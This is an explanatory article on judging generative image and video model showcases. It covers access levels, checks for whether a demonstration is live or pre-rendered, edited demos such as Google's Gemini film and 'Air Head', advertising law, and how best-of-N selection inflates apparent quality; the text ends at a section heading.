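# Judging image-model showcases and evaluating generative models that outsiders cannot try

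## Image models, showcases and levels of access

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The user enters a prompt, which is text (sometimes with an image) describing what to produce, and the model returns a sample, which is one of the many pictures it could have made from that prompt. Text-to-video models do the same for video. Developers have often announced such models with a showcase, a set of outputs they choose and publish to show what the model can do. For some of the best-known models, the showcase was nearly all the public had for months. Those models were closed, meaning that the developer kept the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private and outsiders could not freely query the model. What outsiders can learn about a closed model depends mostly on who writes the prompts and who picks the pictures.

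### From a prompt to a sample

Two designs are common, and both build a picture in many small steps. DALL·E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, treats a picture much like a sentence. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the model takes the caption as up to 256 tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and generates 1,024 image tokens one after another. A separate network then turns the resulting 32-by-32 grid into pixels. The other design is diffusion. OpenAI's *Sora*, the 2024 announcement of a video model, describes a model that starts from something that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps. Google's Imagen (2022) is also a diffusion model. According to Google Research's *Imagen*, it first makes a 64-by-64-pixel picture, which further diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

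Both designs generate images partly at random. For each position in the grid, DALL·E computes the probability of each of 8,192 image tokens and then samples one, and each choice influences the ones after it. A diffusion model starts each time from fresh noise. The prompt also leaves details open. OpenAI's example, "a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise", doesn't specify which way the capybara faces, and so whether the picture needs a shadow. Two images generated from the same prompt will therefore differ, and one may satisfy the prompt while the other fails.

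This randomness is repeatable, though. Computers usually get their random numbers from a formula that generates a long, random-looking sequence from one starting number, the seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the program draws the same picture again, apart from small differences between chips or software versions. Changing only the seed gives a new sample. A tester who commits in advance to seeds 1 to 100 can't quietly swap in a better picture later, and anyone else with the model can repeat the run. The DALL·E and Imagen pages gave prompts but no seeds, which would have been useless anyway to readers who couldn't run the model.

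### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is a claim that a model can produce a certain output at least once. A rate claim gives the model's success rate, which is the share of unselected samples that satisfy the prompt.

Google compared Imagen with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's second image model, on the prompt "A panda making latte art". According to The Decoder's *Imagen*, a news report from the time, three of Imagen's four pictures matched the prompt, showing a panda pouring milk into a coffee, while DALL·E 2 drew a panda's face in the foam all four times. Any one of the three good pictures shows that Imagen can draw the scene, provided that the picture is genuine and unretouched. Four pictures are too few to establish that Imagen succeeds three times in four. Even if they were the first four it produced, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about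 19 to about 99 percent. DALL·E 2's four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 60 percent, so they don't show that it was unable to draw the scene.

A model's success rate also depends on the prompts, so it means little unless they are specified. OpenAI reported that DALL·E's success rate fell sharply as a caption named more objects, and that rewording such a caption without changing its meaning often left no correct pictures.

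A showcase is direct evidence only that a model can produce images like the ones shown. It doesn't establish how often the model does so, because viewers usually can't tell how many prompts or samples the developer tried. (Later sections discuss how much drawing many samples and showing the best can flatter a model.) Knowing that a model can produce such an image can still matter a great deal, for example when a forger needs only one convincing picture and can throw away fifty others. A designer who pays by the image cares about the success rate.

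### Levels of access

Outsiders' access to a model comes in degrees, and each step up adds something that they can vary or write down.

| Access | What an outsider can vary | What an outsider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Published samples only | Nothing | The outputs and captions that the developer chose to print |
| Fixed menu | The choice among phrases that the developer wrote | The output behind each choice, and which choices are missing |
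| Prompts run by an insider (a proxy test) | The wording, and the number of draws if the insider agrees | Whatever the insider sends back |
| Invited preview | Prompts and number of draws, within a quota and house rules | Every output, failures included, though the rules may limit sharing |
| Paid interface | Prompts, number of draws, and the settings that the developer exposes | Every output, refusal, delay and charge |
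| Downloadable weights | Everything, including the seed and the weights themselves | Everything, in a form that others can repeat |

The biggest increase in access is from the fixed menu to the proxy test, where an outsider's own words first reach the model. Google wrote every phrase on Imagen's menu, although combining an animal, its clothes and its hobby could feel to visitors like using the model.

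A less obvious problem with previews is that their rules affect what everyone else sees. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that anyone judging DALL·E 2 from pictures online was seeing a collection missing much of one difficult category.

A paid interface doesn't give full access to an image model, because other software sits between the user and the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes how ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, rewrites the user's text before the image model receives it, so a tester who records only the typed words hasn't recorded the prompt the model used. The service can also change from one day to the next, unlike downloaded weights. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for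 prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. A test of diversity from the week before would have been correct for the old system but not for the new one, which had the same product name. Tests of hosted models therefore need dates.

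### Who could use which model

When OpenAI announced DALL·E on January 5, 2021, the public could not enter prompts. OpenAI instead published a long page of examples with menus.

DALL·E 2 opened in stages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions* (2022) reported on April 6 that OpenAI was keeping the model closed but encouraging researchers to sign up to test it. The first group, by the count in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), was 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. On May 18 the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. On July 20 it started a paid beta and began inviting a million more, as OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) set out, with extra credits at $15 for 115 generations. Until then the users had been, in the words of Michigan Public (2022), "a vetted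 group of testers", mostly researchers, academics, journalists and artists. The waitlist ended on September 28, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022), just under six months after the announcement. Developers could build on the model from November 3, the date of OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). (One version of OpenAI's own timeline puts the weekly intake and the beta a month too early. The posts from the time have the right dates.)

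Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and a second image model, Parti, about four weeks later. The public could not enter prompts into either model. Google released no code for Imagen, and Google Research withheld Parti's model, code and data. It did publish PartiPrompts, a list of more than 1,600 test prompts that outsiders could run on other models but not on Parti. Even the Imagen team needed OpenAI's cooperation for its comparisons. In the paper's acknowledgements, the team thanks three OpenAI researchers for permission to use DALL·E 2 samples and for supplying samples from GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model.

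On February 15, 2024, OpenAI gave Sora to red teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its flaws) and to a number of visual artists, designers and filmmakers, while everyone else could only watch the clips. Subscribers got access almost ten months later, on December 9, but to a different model. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced it as "Sora Turbo", a new and much faster version of the model previewed in February. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with access at first limited to invited users. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on April 26, 2026, so testers can no longer use it to check old results.

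The long wait for access to new models has mostly ended for still images. Developers could use OpenAI's gpt-image-2 on the day it launched in April 2026, and within hours of release OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* cited its first place on the public Image Arena leaderboards. The next version, Images 2.5, reached every tier of ChatGPT user on September 8, the day OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Willison (2026), an independent developer, was running it from a homemade command-line tool the same day. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) was also usable on the day it was announced, November 4. Other companies do the same. The *Product Updates & Changelog* of Runway, a video company, lists three new image models from three developers between November 17 and 20, all open to Runway's paying customers. Anyone who doubts the showcase for one of these models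 can try the model for a small fee.

Access is more mixed for video models and for world models, which generate an environment frame by frame as the user moves through it. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) is a hands-on review of a Chinese video model by reporters with early access. The developer, Sand.ai, had set a price and promised to release the weights later. Google opened its world model Genie 4 on November 18, but only to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access through the Gemini API a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

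Outsiders still have to judge some models from examples chosen by the developer. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (August 31, 2026) presented a model that draws a working software interface in response to the user's mouse, and illustrated it with recorded clips. A clip of someone dragging a shirt onto a figure shows one sequence of actions working, but the more interesting claim is that the model can handle whatever the user does next. GWM Worlds 2 followed three days later, and Runway's *Research Papers* labels it a research preview. For any model that a laboratory has trained but not released, the public is in the same position as in January 2021.

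### Why developers withhold access

In 2022, Google gave misuse and bias as its reasons for not releasing Imagen and Parti to the public. The Imagen team wrote that, in small internal assessments, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The Parti team raised similar concerns and also cited deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. OpenAI gave similar reasons for opening access in stages. *DALL·E 2* describes adding users slowly as the company learned the model's limits and gained confidence in its filters, and *Sora 2* gives safety as the reason for starting with invitations.

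Cost is another reason to limit access, and probably an underrated one. Every sample takes computing time, and video takes far more than still images. When Sora went on sale, OpenAI said it was still "working to make the technology affordable for everyone". Runway also concedes that generating every frame of an interface costs more than serving a prebuilt page.

The role of competition in restricting access is harder to establish. A 2022 news article reposted by the AI Incident Database cites OpenAI's risk document for DALL·E 2, in which OpenAI warned that even a preview could speed up a race by spurring others to invest in the technology. The Imagen, Parti and Sora pages don't list the commercial motive of keeping rivals away from one's best model among their reasons, but it's hard to rule out because DALL·E 2, Imagen and Parti appeared in three successive months.

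These reasons have some merit, but keeping Imagen closed because of its bias prevented outsiders from measuring the fault they would most have wanted to measure. They had to trust Google's short description of it. The Imagen team recognized this problem and promised to look for a framework that would weigh "the value of external auditing" against the risks of open access. Inviting testers helps somewhat, as when OpenAI had 23 outside researchers attack DALL·E 2 in February 2022, before the announcement, but the developer still chooses the testers.

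*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the loss to everyone else. The study ran the same tests on 26 models, covering 12 aspects including bias and toxicity, but could include only models that were accessible in July 2023. DALL·E 2 was one of them. It was strong at matching images to text, but some of its samples showed clear gender and skin-tone bias. The test prompts included PartiPrompts and DrawBench, the list Google had written to evaluate Imagen, but the study could not include Imagen or Parti, which had been announced more than a year earlier.

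## Telling whether a demonstration is live, pre-rendered or edited

The menus on the DALL·E and Imagen pages were pre-rendered demonstrations. When a visitor changed a word in a caption, the page showed a picture that OpenAI or Google had already made, without running the model. This follows from OpenAI's description of how it produced the DALL·E pictures, and it is a safe inference for Imagen. Videos of a model at work are harder to judge, because the viewer has nothing to click on and an editor may have changed the timing, the prompts or the picture.

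### What visitors could change on the two menus

The DALL·E announcement contained what OpenAI called "interactive visuals". Each showed a caption with matching pictures underneath, and readers could swap some of the caption's words for others from a list. In one, the choices of viewpoint included "fisheye lens view" and "a spherical panorama". Readers could not add a word that OpenAI hadn't listed, reword the rest of the caption, or request new pictures for the same caption.

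Readers could only click through OpenAI's own wordings, so they could not discover for themselves that DALL·E had trouble with reworded captions. They knew of it only because OpenAI mentioned it in the text. OpenAI also reported that for several of the visuals it got more consistent results by repeating the caption, sometimes in different words, and that adding "professional high quality" before "illustration" sometimes helped too.

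For each caption, OpenAI displayed 32 pictures that a second model had picked from 512 (the next section covers how this affects apparent quality). Doing this live would have meant generating 512 pictures, or more than half a million image tokens, every time somebody changed a word, which suggests that the page was pre-rendered. OpenAI's description of the picking as "done offline" is weaker evidence, because in context the phrase contrasts OpenAI's method with others that use a similar score during training.

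On the Imagen page, Google Research invited visitors to "Click on a word below and Imagen!" Visitors built a sentence by choosing one phrase from each of six groups.

| Part of the sentence | Phrases on the menu | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | A photo of a; An oil painting of a | 2 |
| Animal | fuzzy panda; British Shorthair cat; Persian cat; Shiba Inu dog; raccoon | 5 |
| Accessory | wearing a cowboy hat and; wearing a sunglasses and | 2 |
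| Clothing | red shirt; black leather jacket | 2 |
| Activity | playing a guitar; riding a bike; skateboarding | 3 |
| Place | in a garden; on a beach; on top of a mountain | 3 |

Seventeen phrases make 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 captions. Storing 360 pictures is easy, whereas running a large diffusion model for every visitor would have been expensive and would have amounted to the public demo that Google said on the same page it was not releasing.

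Reporters described the menu differently. 9to5Google said the site had an interactive demo, shortly after reporting that Google had decided against a public one. The Next Web's *Google takes on OpenAI with flashy text-to-image generator* (2022) explained more precisely that visitors could only combine a few phrases into a constrained sentence. Its writer also predicted that cynics would suspect cherry-picking until Google released the model.

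Every caption on the menu describes one animal wearing two things and doing one activity in one place. None of the 360 captions includes a person, a number, a written word or a second animal. Google Research reported elsewhere on the page that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures significantly more often when the pictures contained no people, so the menu left out a category in which the model was weak. Google may have left people out because it was worried about bias, but even someone who clicked through the entire menu would not have seen how Imagen drew people.

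The more ambitious pictures weren't part of the menu. Google published a dozen of them with their captions, including sprouts spelling "Imagen" as they come out of a book, and a glass duck in front of a landscape painting. Each was a single picture, so visitors couldn't change one word of the caption and see whether the result was still good.

### Five checks for a live model

A visitor can first test an unfamiliar page by typing an odd request, such as "a raccoon holding a sign with the number 4,172". If the page returns exactly that raccoon, a model almost certainly ran, because nobody would have stored that picture in advance. A request for "a cute raccoon" wouldn't show this, because the page could be returning the closest match from a library. A page without a text box isn't necessarily pre-rendered, since a developer worried about abuse might restrict visitors to a fixed menu and still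 run the model at every click.

The second check is to make the same choice several times. A live model normally gives a new sample each time. Filmmakers with early access to Sora got different results when they reran the same prompt, according to fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), an interview with one of them. Getting the identical picture every time suggests a stored file, but the service may also be running the model with a fixed seed or caching results, which means saving the answer to each request and returning it when the request is repeated. Changing one unimportant word usually gets around a cache.

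A page with many stored pictures can also look live for a while. If it had 32 per caption, as OpenAI had for DALL·E, it could show one at random for each click. A visitor can detect this by clicking until a picture repeats. With 32 equally likely pictures, the chance of at least one exact repeat is 51 percent after seven clicks and 91 percent after twelve. A live image model with fresh seeds would practically never repeat a picture exactly, because it has so many possible outputs.

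Speed was once the easiest check. Early Sora users generally waited 10 to 20 minutes for a clip, depending on the time of day and server demand, so a web page that played a new Sora clip the moment a visitor clicked in April 2024 would have been playing a recording. This check is much weaker now that fast image generators can produce a picture in about a second and Runway's Solaris can keep up with mouse movements. A delay doesn't prove much about whether a demonstration is live either, since a programmer can add a progress bar to a stored picture in a few minutes. Variation in the delay is more useful than its length, because a busy live service tends to slow down at peak times and a programmer faking a delay would have to think of imitating that.

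The fourth check takes a little more skill and uses the browser's developer tools, which list every file a page requests. If clicking on "raccoon" makes the browser fetch a picture that the server dates to three weeks ago, the picture is three weeks old, so the click did not generate it. File names can also show that a picture was prepared in advance. The archived DALL·E post links to male_fashion_design.png and bedroom_design.png. OpenAI used these pictures as part of its prompts, but stored outputs would look much the same in the list.

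A request for a file doesn't prove that a picture was pre-rendered, however, because live services commonly save each new picture as a file and then send the browser a link to it. The file's date is better evidence. A cached result will have an old date even if the service is live, which is another reason to test an unlikely combination of words. Some pages download all their pictures when they open, so a click triggers no request. If the menu still works after the visitor disconnects from the internet, the pictures are already on the visitor's computer, unless the page runs a small model in the browser. A determined cheat could still defeat these checks by sending stored pictures from a server address that looks exactly like a model's.

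The developer's own notes are often the best evidence. For DALL·E and Imagen, they nearly settle whether the demonstrations were live, pre-rendered or edited. But a developer can disclose one change and omit another, or put the disclosure where few people will look. Companies also revise old pages without marking the change, so it's worth saving a dated copy.

### Why pre-rendered does not mean faked

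A pre-rendered picture can be a genuine sample, and developers have ordinary reasons to store pictures, mainly cost. If a developer ran the model last week and saved the result, the file is the same as it would have been if the public had watched it appear, and it is equally good evidence that the model can produce such a picture. A picture is fake if the model didn't make it or if somebody retouched it without saying so.

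A live demonstration doesn't necessarily show how often a model fails, which visitors could judge if they were able to try their own prompts. A presenter can rehearse a prompt until it works, note the seed, and then run the model live on stage with the same seed, already knowing the result will be good. The audience would see a real computation but learn no more about the success rate than from a stored picture.

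A large menu also leaves the developer less room for hand-picking. To fill a showcase with twelve pictures, a developer can try hundreds of prompts and drop the failures, but on a menu each phrase has to work with all the others. If Imagen had been unable to draw a raccoon on a skateboard, Google could have removed skateboarding, and lost 120 captions, or removed the raccoon, and lost 72. If it had removed only the bad captions, visitors could have noticed that those combinations were missing.

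Suppose a model satisfies each caption 30 percent of the time and the developer draws eight samples per caption. The chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8 percent. Across 360 captions, that leaves about 21 with no good picture, and someone has to look through 2,880 pictures to find this out. Drawing more samples would fill the gaps, and an automatic scorer like the one OpenAI used would save the labour. A big menu therefore limits the developer's choice of prompts much more than the choice of samples. It doesn't limit the choice of phrases at all, because the developer can test them before building the menu.

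OpenAI's visuals included tasks on which DALL·E performed badly. When asked to combine a snail with a faucet, the model sometimes drew the two separately. OpenAI also tested it on Raven's matrices, a visual IQ test, and it got almost none of the hardest set right. A developer showing only a handful of favourites could have left these results out.

### The Gemini film

On December 6, 2023, Google announced Gemini, a family of language models that can also interpret images, and released a film called "Hands-on with Gemini". The film mainly shows Gemini answering questions about pictures rather than making them, but it is the clearest documented case of an edited AI demonstration. TechCrunch reported that it had a million views in about a day. In it, a person draws, gestures and moves objects while talking, and a voice replies almost at once. The voice comments on a sketch as it grows from a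 squiggle into a duck, tracks a ball of paper under shuffled cups, and puts drawings of planets in order.

No such conversation took place. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson first reported the discrepancy. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made the film by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The human voice in the film read out prompts that people had given Gemini in writing.

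Google had published many of the real prompts itself. In *How it's Made*, posted on the day of the launch, Google creative director Chen (2023) went through several of the scenes. In the film, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. When Chen showed the gestures separately, Gemini described an open hand, a person knocking on a wooden door and the number two. It named the game when Chen showed all three together and typed a question with the hint that this was a game.

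Gemini also had help with the planets and the cups. In the film, the speaker asks only whether the planets are in the correct order, but Chen's written prompt also told Gemini to consider their distance from the sun. For the cups, Chen explained the three positions and gave Gemini two worked examples of a swap, with the ball's new position written out, before asking it to complete a third. Chen wrote that Gemini wouldn't always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to confuse it.

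These changes make the task easier in a way that viewers can't see. A model watching live video has to detect events and pick out the moments that matter, but someone at Google had already done this by choosing the frames. The published prompts support the claim that Gemini could solve these puzzles at least once from selected stills, with some coaching. The film suggests that Gemini could follow events as they happened, but Google offered no evidence for that.

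Google defended the film. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant, said on stage that the video was "completely real", with real prompts and responses, and that Google had shortened parts of it for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, instead wrote in a post quoted by TechCrunch that the film illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. Vinyals also showed a version of the planets test in which Gemini succeeded without the hint about the sun, but only after it was told that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects.

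Hsiao's defence is right about the answers, as even TechCrunch accepted, but it doesn't address the main complaint, which is that viewers thought they were watching someone talk to a model that could see. TechCrunch called the film "fake", which is fair for the interaction but too strong for the outputs. The duck scene is still uncertain because Chen's post didn't include its prompts.

The film's disclosures were accurate but incomplete. Mon (2024), in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, a lawyer's note on the case, records that the words "Sequences shortened throughout" appeared at the start. In the description under the video, partly hidden behind a "more" button, Google added that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Both notices were about time, and viewers had to follow a link to Chen's post to learn that the model had received typed text and still pictures.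 A viewer who read only the notices might reasonably have concluded that Google had changed nothing but the speed.

### "Air Head"

In March 2024 OpenAI published work by artists who had early access to Sora. The best-known piece was "Air Head", a short film by the Toronto production company shy kids about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Although Sora generated all of the footage, the film shows how much a finished piece can differ from what a model returns.

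Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, told fxguide that about a minute and a half of finished film came from hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. He guessed that the team had generated 300 seconds for every second it used, but warned, "My math is bad". The figures don't quite fit together, because ninety seconds at 300 to 1 is seven and a half hours of footage, which would take at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds. Five hundred clips averaging 15 seconds would give a ratio of about 83 to 1. The team probably threw away between dozens and hundreds of seconds for each one it kept.

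This ratio isn't a failure rate, because editors discard good footage too. The team also asked for long clips to have a better chance of finding a usable stretch. Cederberg's estimate that a request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten is closer to a success rate.

The repairs are more informative than the ratio. Sora didn't keep the balloon the same from shot to shot. Sometimes it wasn't yellow, sometimes it had a face on it, and often a string hung down the front of the man's shirt. The team isolated the balloon and recoloured it, and removed the faces and strings by hand. Sora also couldn't produce an upward camera move from the man's jeans to the balloon, so the team generated a tall, still framing and slid a crop up it. Many clips looked like slow motion, so the editors sped them up. They also stabilised and colour-graded footage, added film grain, enlarged the low-resolution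 pictures with a separate AI tool, and used Cederberg's own voice.

Much of the consistency of the character's head in "Air Head" was the work of shy kids, though a viewer would naturally credit Sora. The film is good evidence that three people could make a charming short with Sora in about two weeks, but it is nearly useless for measuring what the model itself gets right. The clips from OpenAI's original showcase are more useful for that, and a later section describes how researchers measured them.

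Futurism reported that OpenAI had presented the film without any disclaimer about extra editing, but OpenAI's page has a sentence explaining that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated. Either Futurism missed the sentence or OpenAI added it later, and a copy of the page saved in March 2024 would show which. Even with the sentence, readers could not have known how much editing was done, because "edited" can mean anything from trimming a clip to repainting the main character's head in shot after shot.

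### An advertisement with an older answer

A 2025 case depended on a different check, looking for the output elsewhere. Google made a Super Bowl advertisement in which Gemini appeared to write a description of smoked gouda for a Wisconsin cheese shop. *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper* (Ivanova, 2025) and other reports pointed out that the description wrongly claimed gouda made up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, defended the figure by saying that several websites carried it. The shop's owner told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, much the same, but asked Google to change the advertisement. Google later removed the figure.

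Reporters at The Verge then found the same description in an August 2020 copy of the shop's site on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, Thurrott reported. That was more than three years before Google launched Gemini. Futurism set out two possibilities: Gemini had not written the text, or it had copied the shop's existing text. The archived page is consistent with both. Either way, the advertisement appeared to show a model composing new text, but the text was several years old.

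For pictures, the equivalent check is a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online. A copy older than the model would show that the model didn't create the picture. Finding no copy proves very little, because most retouched or hand-picked pictures have never appeared anywhere else.

### Advertising law on demonstrations

American law on staged demonstrations goes back to *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Chief Justice Warren, 1965), which concerned three television commercials for Rapid Shave, a Colgate shaving cream. In each, a razor shaved clean what looked like sandpaper moments after someone had applied the cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking.

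By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer contested the finding that it had misrepresented the speed. The remaining question was whether the hidden prop was deceptive in itself. The Court ruled against Colgate even on the assumption that the product worked as shown and that the company had done a real experiment to prove it. Colgate had falsely told viewers in the commercials that they were seeing the proof for themselves, when they were relying on the company's word without knowing it.

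The order that the Court upheld bars an advertiser from presenting a test, experiment or demonstration as actual proof of a claim that matters to buyers if, because of an undisclosed mock-up or prop, the test is not genuine and does not prove the claim. Props remain legal for other purposes. Warren's example was an ice cream commercial that uses a scoop of mashed potatoes, where the potato isn't there as additional proof of anything. Colgate had also argued that real sandpaper would look like plain coloured paper on television, but Warren answered that an advertiser has to do without a demonstration that the medium can't show truthfully.

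The Gemini film is more like the sandpaper than the ice cream. Its title described it as hands-on, and viewers thought they were seeing the model respond to speech and video when Google had substituted text and still images. Hsiao's point that the responses were real would not be a complete defense under this test, because a true claim about the product doesn't excuse a false demonstration. Google would have had other arguments, such as that it had linked to a post with the real prompts. A court would also have to ask whether the substitution mattered to anyone's decision. The FTC (2016) restated its general rule that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do.

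Such a case would be much harder to bring over the other demonstrations. Imagen's menu invited people to click and "Imagen", but Google wasn't selling the model and stated on the same page that there was no public demo. "Air Head" is a short film, not a test, so the hand-painted balloon is closer to the mashed potato, unless someone presents the film as proof of what Sora produces unaided.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, opened an inquiry into whether the Gemini film accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced on September 12, nine months after the launch, that Google had agreed to unlist the video, so that it would no longer come up in searches, and not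 to post it on other channels. The division did not review the claims on their merits, but for compliance purposes it treats them as if it had recommended dropping them. People can still watch the film next to the blog post that explains how Google made it.

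## How much selection can inflate apparent quality

Even unretouched samples can make a model look much better than it is, because the developer chooses which ones to publish. Generating many samples to choose from takes little time. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) timed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model anyone can download, at 1.75 seconds per picture on one data-centre chip. At that speed, a developer can generate 512 samples for a prompt in about fifteen minutes and publish only one.

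### Where selection enters

The most familiar kind of selection is best-of-N, in which the developer draws N samples for a single prompt and shows only the best. If a person chooses by hand, this is cherry-picking. In reranking, a second model scores the samples and a program keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Developers can also choose among prompt wordings. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to get Google's Parti to draw a horse on top of an astronaut, as they describe in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*. They failed whenever the prompt contained the word "riding". They had to ask for "a horse sitting on an astronaut's shoulders", and most of the results still had errors, such as an astronaut on the horse. Someone who sees only the good picture and its caption won't know that the obvious wording failed.

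Developers can also choose which settings to use for a showcase. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its most probable image tokens. OpenAI found that this sometimes helped DALL·E render text, but made the pictures simpler and less realistic. The DALL·E paper used a lower temperature for the figure that shows the model's range, which includes a tapir made of accordion, a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater, neon signs and a cat redrawn as a sketch, but did not do so by default for its other samples.

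The choice of prompts can also inflate apparent quality. Yu and colleagues used animals as stand-ins for people in many of their prompts for Parti, and found that bears, wombats and raccoons gave better pictures more reliably than geckos, insects and fish, probably because their paws look more like hands. The paper's page of selected pictures includes a wombat in a Hawaiian shirt and a raccoon in a top hat, though it also includes a frog reading a newspaper. A developer can also leave out whole types of task. Parti failed almost completely when a prompt gave counts for two kinds of object, and its choice between left and right was usually random. We know this because Yu and colleagues published a long, illustrated list of failures, which few showcases include.

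Choosing which model to announce can also inflate apparent quality. Suppose a company trains ten equally good variants that each satisfy half of all prompts, tests each on 200 prompts with one sample per prompt, and announces the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the company would report about 55 percent for a 50 percent model even without cherry-picking any images. Something similar can happen when companies test private variants on public leaderboards, which a later section covers.

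### The chance of at least one good picture

Suppose a model satisfies a prompt with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table shows this calculation for three success rates. The values of N come from real cases: the Parti paper showed the best and worst of eight pictures, a fourteen-prompt test of DALL·E 2 (described later) used ten pictures per prompt, and OpenAI generated 512 for each caption on its DALL·E page.

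| Success rate of one sample | At least one success in 8 | In 10 | In 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 9.6% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 40.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

If someone generates 512 images and shows only the successes, a model that fails 99 times in 100 looks the same as one that fails 9 times in 10. Even a model that succeeds only once in about 740 tries has a 50% chance of producing at least one good image in 512 draws.

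Inflating apparent quality is even easier if the developer can also drop prompts. With the 1 percent model and eight samples per prompt, about one prompt in thirteen will yield a good picture, so a page of twelve good pictures takes about 155 prompts and 1,240 samples. At Stable Diffusion's speed, that is 36 minutes of computing, plus the time somebody needs to look through the results.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so putting an average success rate into it can give a badly wrong answer. Bhatnagar tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts, and single samples were correct 41.2 percent of the time. With p = 0.412 and N = 16, the formula gives a 99.98 percent chance of at least one correct picture, but only 75.6 percent of the prompts had one among 16 samples. The average mixes prompts that the model nearly always gets right with prompts that it nearly always gets wrong,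 and extra samples make little difference to either kind.

Some prompts remain unsolved even after many samples. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that a further-trained version of the model could solve but the original could not in 128 tries. After 1,024 tries, the original had solved ten of them. Most of the other ten specified both a position and unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Developers can make a rare success look routine by selecting it, but they can't select a picture that the model never produces. A good picture for such a difficult prompt is therefore some evidence of the model's ability, even if the developer picked it from a thousand.

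### Keeping 32 of 512

The selection behind the DALL·E menu is unusually easy to analyse because OpenAI published its rule, which was to keep 32 of 512 samples per caption. OpenAI chose the 32 using CLIP, its own model for rating how well a picture matches a text. It wrote that it did no manual cherry-picking "aside from the thumbnails and standalone images" outside the interactive visuals. That exception is significant because readers see the thumbnails before they open anything. OpenAI also acknowledged that reranking can have "a dramatic impact on sample quality".

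Thirty-two is one sixteenth of 512, or 6.25 percent. If CLIP were a perfect selector, it would fill the whole grid with good pictures once 6.25 percent of the samples were good. The viewer would see 32 successes from a model that fails fifteen times out of sixteen, whereas a grid of 32 unselected samples would contain about two. (At exactly this rate luck matters, because the number of good samples in 512 varies around 32. The grid would fill completely a little more than half the time. With a success rate of about 8 percent it would fill 95 percent of the time.)

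A published selection rule also lets a reader calculate a minimum success rate. If ten of the 32 pictures match the caption, then at least ten of the 512 samples did, or about 2 percent. The true share could be far higher, because CLIP may have ranked other matching pictures too low to be shown. A reader can't make this calculation from a single hand-picked picture with no stated N.

Quality is often a matter of degree, so suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best 6.25 percent of samples are then those more than 1.53 standard deviations above average. Their mean is about 1.97 standard deviations above average (the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, 0.123, divided by the fraction kept, 0.0625). A picture of that quality is better than about 97.5 percent of unselected samples. The single best of 512 would be about 3.04 standard deviations above average.

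### Imperfect selectors

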